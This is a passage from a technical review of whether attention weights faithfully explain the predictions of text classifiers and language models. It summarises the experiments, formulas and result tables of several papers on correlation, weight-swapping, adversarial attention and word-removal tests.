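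For the leave-one-out scores, Jain and Wallace also needed to measure how far the output moved when they deleted a word. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of label probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat y_{1i}-\hat y_{2i}|.$$

With two labels, the distance is the change in the probability of either label. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.97 to 0.50, the distance is 0.47.

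The table gives the average tau between attention and each score for some of the datasets. Where two figures appear, they are the lowest and highest averages across the labels. In the last column, a much simpler network replaces the recurrent one.

| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
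| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Sentence inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Across all the datasets, the average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent network and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the simple one. A tau of 0.08 means that the two scores put 54% of word pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A tau of 0.47 means the order matches for about 74% of pairs, and 0.84 means it matches for 92%.

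The simple network, which Jain and Wallace call the "average" encoder, computes each vector $h_t$ from word $t$ alone, so the weight on a position really is a weight on one word. The formulas support their suspicion about the mixing of words in the recurrent network. Jain and Wallace computed their gradients with the attention weights held fixed. If $x_t$ is the vector for word $t$, $\theta$ the final layer's parameters and $\sigma'$ the slope of the output function, the gradients in the averaging and the recurrent network are

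$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial x_t}=\sigma'\,\alpha_t\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial x_t}=\sigma'\sum_s\alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

In the averaging network, as in the simplified transformer of Lopardo and colleagues, a word's own attention weight multiplies its gradient, so the weight and the gradient must agree to some extent. In the recurrent network, a word affects the vectors at every position, and its gradient depends on all the weights. A word with almost no attention can have a large gradient if it changes the vector at a position with a lot of attention.

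Kendall's tau may make attention look worse than it is, because it counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 tokens. If only 10 tokens in a review are relevant, 89% of the pairs consist of two irrelevant words, and their order may be little more than noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but answer that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores, yet those agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average, except in sentence inference. Jain and Wallace also point to the high agreement in the averaging network, but that is weaker evidence, because there the attention weight multiplies the gradients of irrelevant words too. They concede that attention and the other scores may still agree well on the few most important words.

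A more basic objection is that two scores can disagree without either being wrong. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) argue in *Order in the Court* that rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar, and that different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction, there may be no correct way to rank them by importance. The researchers compared attention with LIME and with four methods based on gradients or similar calculations. They tested two models, a recurrent classifier like Jain and Wallace's and the small transformer DistilBERT, for which they used attention rollout instead of the raw weights.

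On the recurrent classifier, the average tau was 0.43 among the other methods and 0.18 between them and attention. On DistilBERT, the other methods agreed with each other even less than with attention, with an average tau of 0.11 compared with 0.17. So if disagreement with other scores is a reason to reject attention on a transformer, it is also a reason to reject the other scores.

The objection is much weaker for the recurrent classifiers that Jain and Wallace studied. Gradient methods may agree with one another because their calculations are similar, but LIME uses no gradients. On film reviews, it still had a tau of 0.65 with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text. Attention's tau with Integrated Gradients was only 0.22. When two such different methods agree and attention doesn't, attention is more likely to be wrong, though the comparison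 can't prove it.

In a longer version of the work, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) recommend checking whether explanations match human intuition for the use in question. This would be a step backwards for anyone who wants to know what the model did, because it measures how plausible an explanation seems to people.

### Shuffled weights and weights chosen to mislead

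Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights. They ran a trained classifier on a text, kept the vectors $h_t$, and randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions. They repeated the shuffle 100 times per text and took the median change in the output.

"Attention is not Explanation" opens with a film review whose writer wondered after 15 minutes whether to leave, and later wrote "what a waste of time". The classifier's output was 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, and its attention map highlighted "waste". The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the attention weights and the gradients was 0.29. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. The output function flattens near 0 and 1, so this small change reflects a larger one in the score that goes into the function. An increase from 0.01 to 0.016, for example, means that the score rose from −4.6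 to −4.1. But the prediction would still have been negative whichever words had received the weight.

The same was true of many other texts, even when one word had a very large weight. This matters because shuffling nearly equal weights would change little in any model.

Random shuffling is a crude way to look for alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

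$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\tilde\alpha)=\tfrac12\sum_t\alpha_t\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}+\tfrac12\sum_t\tilde\alpha_t\ln\frac{\tilde\alpha_t}{m_t},\qquad m_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\tilde\alpha_t}{2}.$$

It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. Swapping the weights of "terrible" and "overall", so that 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, gives 0.25. The search was for weights $\tilde\alpha$ that

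$$\text{maximize }\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice they looked for several such sets at once and also required them to differ from each other.

For many texts, the search came close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting either heatmap as the reason is misleading. Very different weights were only somewhat harder to find when the original weights were concentrated on one word.

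Some success was inevitable, because the output for two labels depends on a single number. With 179 tokens, the weights must sum to 1 and keep that number the same, which leaves 177 independent directions in which to change them. This is even more freedom than a head's weights can have on a long text under the null-space argument.

The diabetes summaries were an exception. When the classifier had found diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction fails if the classifier doesn't attend to them. When the classifier had found no diabetes, the weights were easy to replace, which makes sense because no particular word shows that a disease is absent.

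Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why the weights matter so little elsewhere. Leaving out a constant, the score that the classifier turns into a probability is

$$\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t),$$

so each position has a score of its own, and attention only averages these scores. Tutek and Šnajder calculated what the classifier would have predicted if all the attention had been on one position. In an example from the film sentences, most positions, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the full prediction. On world or business news, the average for a single position was 0.89. When every position gives the same answer, any set of weights does too. The recurrent network has already made the decision and copied it to every position before attention comes in, so it makes no difference to the output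 which word the map colours.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and directed their reply at the experiments that replace the weights. Their argument that attention can provide one explanation among several applies most clearly to texts with repeated evidence. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces an example from Jain and Wallace in which the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is where Sandra is. The original weights are higher for the second "garden" and the replacement weights are higher for the first, but the output is almost the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter are not surprised that another copy of the right word gives the right answer. This reply doesn't work for the film review, because "was" is not another sign of a bad film.

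They also argue that attention weights cannot be replaced independently, because the network learned to compute them together with everything else. Jain and Wallace broke that link by choosing new weights separately for each text, and never showed that any trained network would produce such weights. Ju and colleagues (2021), cited in Bibal and colleagues' overview of the debate, went further and said that a model with manipulated weights is no longer a trained model, so the manipulation is meaningless.

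Changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed is an ordinary way to find out what that part does. If a prediction stays the same however the attention weights are shuffled, it didn't depend on them, even if the network would never have produced the shuffled weights itself. The objection that the network wouldn't produce such weights is much stronger against the claim that the replacement heatmaps are equally good explanations, because the weights behind those heatmaps played no part in the actual decision. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might have been very unlikely to produce them.

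### Uniform weights and repeated training

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same kind of recurrent classifier and six of the two-label datasets. They first trained a network whose attention weights were always equal. They argued that if this network performed as well as the original, the dataset did not require attention and was unsuitable for testing whether attention explains anything.

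The table gives their results as F1 scores out of 100. An F1 score combines the share of texts labelled positive that really are positive with the share of positive texts that the classifier found. The last column comes from Tutek and Šnajder, who instead trained a similar network with ordinary attention and made its weights equal only after training.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights during training | Loss | Loss from equal weights after training |
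|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 | 6.9 | F1 falls to 0 |
| Anaemia | 93.8 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| Film reviews | 90.2 | 87.9 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Film sentences | 83.1 | 82.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Hockey or baseball | 94.2 | 93.4 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| World or business news | 96.4 | 96.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two datasets from the remaining tests and kept the film sentences as a borderline case. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". But a network trained without learned weights is a different network, so the same caution applies as with Yang and colleagues' review classifiers. The last column of the table suggests that the ordinary network did rely on its weights. On hockey or baseball posts, Tutek and Šnajder's network lost 9.8 points when they made its weights equal. The loss was 35.2 points when the network used scaled dot-product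 attention instead of the additive form used for the table.

When Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights of their ordinary network, its F1 score fell by 13.4 points on film reviews and by 22.4 on the anaemia dataset. These losses qualify the film review example, because they show that the weights clearly mattered for some texts, even if the median change was small for many others.

To measure how much attention weights vary by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the network eight more times from different random starting points, or "seeds". The weights stayed surprisingly similar on the film sentences but varied a great deal on diabetes summaries with a negative label. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found on those summaries less remarkable. Equally trained networks can give different maps for the same summary, but each map could still be faithful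 to its own network, because the networks may have reached the same label in different ways.

### A network trained to attend elsewhere

To avoid detaching weights from the model, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, the adversary, to copy the original's outputs while computing different attention weights. With $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original, the training minimized

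$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of difference related to the Jensen-Shannon divergence but without an upper limit. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis in training on making the weights different and less on keeping the outputs similar. The adversary must use one set of parameters for all texts, whereas Jain and Wallace's search could choose weights for each text separately. The table shows the results for $\lambda=0.001$.

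| Dataset | Original's F1 | Adversary's F1 | Average change in output (TVD) | Average difference in weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 69.0 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| Film sentences | 83.1 | 81.5 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| Film reviews | 90.2 | 90.5 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

Some of the change in output isn't due to the different weights. With $\lambda=0$, when the second network only had to copy the original, the average change was already between 0.008 and 0.032.

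Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easily one can manipulate attention weights, because for a given change in output, the adversary's weights differed less from the originals than the weights found by the text-by-text search did. In the sentence "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the adversary kept more than a tenth of the weight on each of several words.

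They also acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, and the table supports it strongly. On film reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the original model even though its weights differed from the original's by close to the maximum of 0.69. Diabetes was again the exception, with a loss of 8.5 points. A milder setting avoided this loss but reduced the difference in weights to 0.409.

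Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment and found it hard to draw conclusions from it. An adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes may use the same patterns in the data, and therefore similar attention, so the test may understate how different the weights could be. A large difference is also ambiguous, because the adversary may have moved its attention to irrelevant words or to other words that are just as relevant.

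### Attention weights as guides for a simpler model

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They built a classifier that processes each word without access to the words around it and then takes a weighted average. They either gave it fixed weights from different sources or let it learn its own. The figures are F1 scores.

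| Source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Recurrent network | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Adversary ($\lambda=0.001$) | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The recurrent network's weights helped the simple classifier on every dataset, even more than weights the classifier had learned for itself. With them, the classifier also scored higher than the recurrent network trained with equal weights, although by only 0.2 points on film sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights are not arbitrary and capture something about the importance of words that doesn't depend on the model. But the recurrent network computes its weights after processing the whole text, so some of the benefit may come from information about context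 that the simple classifier lacks.

The adversary's weights were usually poor guides, and on both film datasets they were much worse than equal weights. They did better on the anaemia dataset, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to its imbalanced labels and to the small number of words in its summaries that signalled the label. These kept the adversary's weights closer to the original ones, in their account.

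Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversary's weights are not a real alternative to the original ones. This is a good reply to the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are faithful. A classifier that processes each word separately gets little information about a film from "was", whereas the recurrent network can use the vector at "was" because it also contains information from the rest of the review. The test therefore shows that the original weights tend to fall on informative words. It doesn't show whether the recurrent network's decision depended on those words. The adversary is also an accurate classifier with an uninformative attention map, and Pruthi and colleagues later deliberately built models that produce such maps.

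### What remains in dispute

Despite their titles, the two papers agree that attention in recurrent classifiers correlates poorly with other importance scores, that very different weights can often give nearly the same predictions, and that the vector at a position mixes information from several words. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) add that the results depend on the task and that nobody can say with certainty what attention weights reveal about models in general.

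The main disagreement is whether an explanation has to be the only one. Jain and Wallace want to know which words were responsible for a prediction, and they hold that if several parts of a text would each have been enough, the model should highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that, on this strict definition, finding very different weights for the same prediction is a problem. But they think many people want just a plausible account of the decision, and that only tests with people can show whether attention provides it. Jain and Wallace's evidence about faithfulness therefore largely stands, although the adversary is better evidence than the weights Jain and Wallace chose for each text.

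Jain and Wallace also concede that they tested only a few forms of attention and no tasks in which the model writes text. They add that the threshold at which a correlation is high enough to rely on attention is subjective. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that the type of task matters a great deal. They argue that when the input is a single text, attention only acts as a gate that controls how much of each vector gets through. When a task involves a second text, as in translation or sentence inference, changing the weights does much more damage, and attention correlates with other importance scores. Jain and Wallace's results fit this only in part. Randomly shuffling the weights had larger effects on the questions about CNN news, but tau on those questions was among the lowest they measured.

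### Keeping hidden states close to their words

If the trouble comes from vectors that no longer represent their own words, one could train the network to keep them closer. A classifier has no reason to do this by itself, because it only has to get the label right. Tutek and Šnajder tried several remedies. The most direct, which they call tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of its word, averaged over the $T$ words of the text:

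$$\mathcal L_{\text{tying}}=\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy hides some of the words at random during training and makes the network guess them as an additional task.

Tying reduced accuracy only slightly and made the weights matter much more. On film reviews, the F1 score fell from 88.3 to 87.1, while the drop caused by shuffling the weights grew from 13.4 points to 43.3. On film sentences, that drop grew from 5.0 points to 18.0. Neutral words alone also no longer predicted the label. On the task of classifying news as world or business, the average prediction from a single position fell from 0.89 to 0.62, closer to the 0.5 of a word that favours neither label.

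This is the best evidence that mixing caused much of what Jain and Wallace observed. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), also cited by Bibal and colleagues, had some success with a related remedy that makes the hidden states of different words less alike. Neither remedy helps explain a classifier that was trained without it.

Tutek and Šnajder also show less about faithfulness than they suggest. They define faithful weights as those that favour the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. If a network relied on "Leeds" to recognize negative reviews, and attended to it, its weights would not count as faithful by that definition, although its map would be accurate. Predictions must depend on the weights for a map to be faithful, but that dependence is not enough, and Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof.

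A preliminary experiment added more recurrent layers below the attention layer. Without a remedy, shuffling the attention weights lowered the score on film reviews by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. This smaller effect is expected, since more layers mean more mixing of information between words before attention is applied.

Replacing learned attention weights with equal weights can reduce accuracy much more in transformers, which have attention in every layer, than in recurrent classifiers. When Neely and colleagues trained their recurrent classifier with equal weights, it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on each of five datasets. DistilBERT with equal weights lost 1.1 points on film reviews and 1.9 on film sentences, but 10.1 on the sentence inference data that Jain and Wallace had used and 18.0 on a more varied inference dataset. Transformers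 therefore need their learned attention weights for at least some tasks, which Wiegreffe and Pinter require before asking whether the weights explain anything.

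## Experiments that remove the words a model attends to

If a model bases its decision on the words it attends to, removing those words should change the decision sooner than removing others. Jain and Wallace's correlations showed that attention weights differ from other importance scores, but not which scores are wrong. To compare the scores, researchers rank the words by each one, remove words in that order, and see which order changes the decision after the fewest removals.

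### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, credits the two most common measures to DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted label falls when one removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when one keeps only those words. With $x$ for the text, $r$ for the highlighted words and $y$ for the predicted label,

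$$\text{comp}=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x\setminus r),\qquad \text{suff}=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid r).$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose the classifier that labels any review mentioning Leeds as negative assigns a probability of 0.97 to "negative" for the whole review "Cold soup, rude waiter. Posted from Leeds."

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
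|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leeds" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| "cold", "rude" | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Both measures favour the faithful heatmap over the plausible one.

The two measures can conflict when a text repeats its evidence, for example by using both "terrible" and "awful". A heatmap that highlights only "terrible" has a sufficiency near 0, which is good, and a comprehensiveness near 0, which is bad. Sun recommends treating such measures as specific diagnostic tests. In Sun's experiments, heatmaps that scored well on faithfulness were not necessarily good at showing whether a model had used the context it was given.

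### Counting the weights that have to go

Attention gives every word a weight, so researchers have to decide how many words count as highlighted. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this choice by removing items in order of attention weight, starting with the highest, until the predicted label changed. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of film, Yelp and Amazon reviews. Some were versions of Yang and colleagues' hierarchical network, whose final attention layer weights sentences, and others had a single attention layer over all the words.

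The researchers left the text intact. They set the chosen weights in the final attention layer to 0, scaled up the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the last step of the classifier. If the words in "terrible film overall" have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of −3, 0 and 1, the output is −1.9. Removing the weight on "terrible" leaves weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of 0.27, so the label changes from negative to positive.

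This test is lenient on attention because it doesn't account for how the network mixed the words beforehand, and checks only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors they multiply.

Serrano and Smith removed one attention weight at a time. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most exceptions the two changes were almost equal. But many of the differences were tiny, even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the hierarchical networks with recurrent layers, neither removal changed the predicted label for 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset. This surprised Serrano and Smith because these networks usually assigned weights to ten or fewer sentences.

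The ideal test of a whole ranking would compare it with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the label, but finding that set is impractical because even 20 sentences have over a million subsets. Serrano and Smith instead compared removing items in order of attention with three other orders: random, by the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. If another order regularly flips the label with fewer removals, attention does not reliably rank the most important items first.

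Removing words in order of attention often flipped the label sooner than removing them in random order, but in many cases it took more removals than either gradient order. The experiments used 16 trained classifiers whose recurrent or convolutional layers mixed words before the attention step. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of the classifiers, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts.

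Removing words in order of attention can take more removals to flip a label than removing them in order of gradient. Suppose "film" has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0, "terrible" has 0.3 and −2, and "overall" has 0.2 and 1. The weighted sum is −0.4, so the label is negative. The attention order removes "film" first, which lowers the output to −0.8 once the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The label flips only after "terrible" is removed too. The gradient order starts with "terrible", because it has the most negative value, and flips the label with one removal.

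The orders that use gradients have an advantage in this test. If $d$ is the probability of the predicted label, then, ignoring the rescaling of the other weights,

$$d(\alpha)-d(\alpha\text{ with }\alpha_i\text{ set to }0)\approx\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial\alpha_i}.$$

The product of weight and gradient estimates what the experiment measures. The experiment is fair to attention if "important" means "makes a difference when removed", but anyone who rejects that definition has less reason to be impressed by the result.

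All the removal orders worked poorly on the recurrent networks. For those with attention over individual words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large fraction of the words, including many with very small weights, before the label changed. An explanation that needs hundreds of words isn't much use to a person, even if no shorter one exists. The counts leave out texts whose label never changed, even after Serrano and Smith removed everything and substituted a vector of zeros.

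The mixing of information between words explains much of this. When convolutional layers replaced the recurrent ones, each vector contained information only from its word's close neighbours, and labels flipped much sooner. With no mixing, they flipped sooner still, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Leaving out the recurrent layers lowered the single-layer networks' accuracy by between 3.2 and 6.4 points. These results fit Tutek and Šnajder's finding that a recurrent network can copy its decision to nearly every position.

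### Words that count against the decision

Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map cannot show whether a word supported a decision or counted against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The classifier labelled the review negative, so the praise counted against the label, but both phrases had attention weights of the same sign.

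Liu and colleagues' test removes the word with the largest absolute score. The resulting fall in the model's confidence is in effect the word's leave-one-out score. The explanation fails if the two scores have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails whenever removing the most attended word makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues removed words in three ways and averaged the results: they deleted the word, set its attention weight to 0, or replaced it with a placeholder. The table shows how often each score failed.

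| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of attention mainly to its missing sign, but the last two rows of the table suggest that this is only part of the cause. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient still never gives a negative score, yet it halved the failures on Yelp reviews and did even better on news, so it must have picked different words. Multiplying by the gradient's sign alone keeps the same top word on these two datasets and only corrects its direction. Attention therefore sometimes picks the wrong word and sometimes picks an influential word without showing its direction. Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based scores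 also have no sign, and they were among the worst in the test.

The test ignores the size of the change, so a rise in confidence of 0.001 counts as a failure just as a rise of 0.5 does. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended item often changes very little, so some of the failures may be close to noise. Failures are also stronger evidence against interpreting dark words as support for the decision than against interpreting them as words that mattered either for or against it. Someone with the second interpretation could accept a failure and still trust the map.

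Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are hardly affected by the problem. Liu and colleagues computed both by removing or keeping the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the results, so one word with the wrong direction has little effect on the average. Sufficiency scores for attention were nearly the same on inputs where it passed the test as on inputs where it failed. In two models that answer questions about images, attention failed about 40% of the time, but its sufficiency scores were comparable to or better than those of attention multiplied by its gradient.

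### Scaling the weights

Multiplying attention by its gradient, which did so well in both sets of experiments, changes only the explanation. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, also changed the model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score that is the same in every text, and multiplied it into the weighted sum:

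$$c=\sum_i\alpha_i\,s_i\,h_i,\qquad s_i=u_i\sum_k e_{ik}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$ after mixing, $e_{ik}$ are the components of the word's own vector before any mixing, and $u_i$ is a number the model learns for that word. They hoped that a score without context would offset some of the mixing. This is the simplest of their three versions of "task-scaling", and in most comparisons it did about as well as the other two or better.

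They tested it on five datasets, with BERT and four simpler networks below the attention layer. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they deleted words from the text itself and reran the whole model. The table gives the average share of a text that they had to delete before the label changed, for two ways of computing attention weights.

| Order of deletion | Additive, ordinary | Additive, scaled | Dot-product, ordinary | Dot-product, scaled |
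|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 44% | 39% | 60% | 52% |
| Gradient | 36% | 21% | 42% | 22% |
| Attention × gradient | 32% | 17% | 41% | 21% |

Task-scaling did little to improve attention weights alone as explanations. When Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted only the most attended word, task-scaling lowered the share of labels that changed from 8.4% to 7.3% with additive attention and from 5.4% to 4.3% with dot-product attention. When they ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient, the share rose from 11.7% to 14.0% and from 8.2% to 11.8%, respectively. The difference may follow from the formula, in which a word's contribution depends on both $s_i$ and $\alpha_i$. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes $s_i$, but the attention weight does not.

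BERT benefited too. With attention multiplied by its gradient, the share of words researchers had to delete to change its prediction fell from 52% to 29%. On the long anaemia summaries, the average number of tokens they had to delete across all the networks fell from 220 to 44. Accuracy stayed about the same.

It is less clear whether the explanations became more faithful. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that task-scaling also reduced the number of deletions needed to change a model's label in most cases when they ranked words by leave-one-out scores or Integrated Gradients, neither of which uses attention. The scaled models may simply change their labels more easily, no matter which words are deleted. The same doubt applies to their finding that attention multiplied by its gradient beat other scores in 40 of 50 comparisons, because they computed that score on scaled models and the others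 on ordinary ones.

### Damage from the removal itself

If deleting half the words of a review changes the model's label, the missing words may have been the reason for the original label, or the model may just be reacting to text that no customer would write. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) require faithful importance scores to meet two basic conditions. The first is "agreement", meaning that the scores predict what happens when the input changes, and the second is "validity", meaning that the model encountered that kind of change in training. Without validity, the output for a text with a missing word reflects how the model extrapolates. They make the same objection to replacing words with zeros, random tokens or a placeholder that the model never learned to handle.

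Their remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by reconstructing texts with random tokens masked. Masking a word to measure its importance then gives the model a familiar kind of input. Few of the classifiers in the attention debate were trained this way, so by this standard most of the removal results are suspect.

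The standard is sensible, but a model that has learned to fill gaps to meet it may infer a masked word from its neighbours. Masking "not" in "not good, in fact dreadful" might not change the model's decision, even if the model relied on "not" when it was there. Training a model to handle gaps also can't show whether attention explains the decisions of a model already trained in the usual way.

Removing words can change a model's output simply because the text is damaged. Comparing several orders of removal on the same model partly controls for this, because every order damages the text. Serrano and Smith also limited one kind of damage by rescaling the weights. But the comparison fully controls for damage only if the damage doesn't depend on which words are missing. If a model can't process a sentence without punctuation, a score that ranks punctuation highly will look faithful even if punctuation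 wasn't a reason for the model's decision.

### Scores that keep more words

Another way to limit the damage is to remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In these "soft" tests, each word has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. To measure sufficiency, one keeps the word's vector with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces it with zeros. To measure comprehensiveness, one removes it with probability $s_i$. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's original output probabilities and those for the altered text, and $D_0$ the distance when every vector is zero. Then

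$$\text{soft suff}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{soft comp}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}.$$

Higher is better for both, unlike in the original definition of sufficiency.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.26. The first will tend to get a better sufficiency score simply because the model has more of the text.

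Their correction raises every score to a power $\gamma$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\gamma}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. In the example, a power of 2 makes the first method's scores identical to the second's. They repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve.

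The experiments used Llama and Mistral models, which are "decoder-only", meaning they generate text and mask attention to later tokens. The table gives sufficiency results for film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The two columns of scores are on different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original score | Corrected score |
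|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient score | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

In the original test, random scores ranked second among eight methods, which is enough to discredit the test. After the correction, random scores ranked last, attention rose from seventh to first, and Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation, rose from last to second.

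Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, essentially multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and sets negative products to zero. This discards the sign, which was very useful in the polarity test. They chose how many layers it uses for each model and dataset using the same measures they later reported, which probably inflates its scores.

The researchers acknowledge that the correction doesn't remove the damage from zeroed vectors. On film sentences, most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. The researchers can't tell whether this is because the model needs more of the context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

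### Where the tests disagree

In most of these experiments, ranking words by attention works better than ranking them at random, so the weights contain some information about each word's influence. Whether other scores contain more depends on the model, the task and how the words are removed. Huang and Chan also deleted tokens outright, 5% at a time, and measured how readily the label changed. The table shows their results for the smaller Llama model. Higher scores are better.

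| Order of deletion | Film reviews | Film sentences | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
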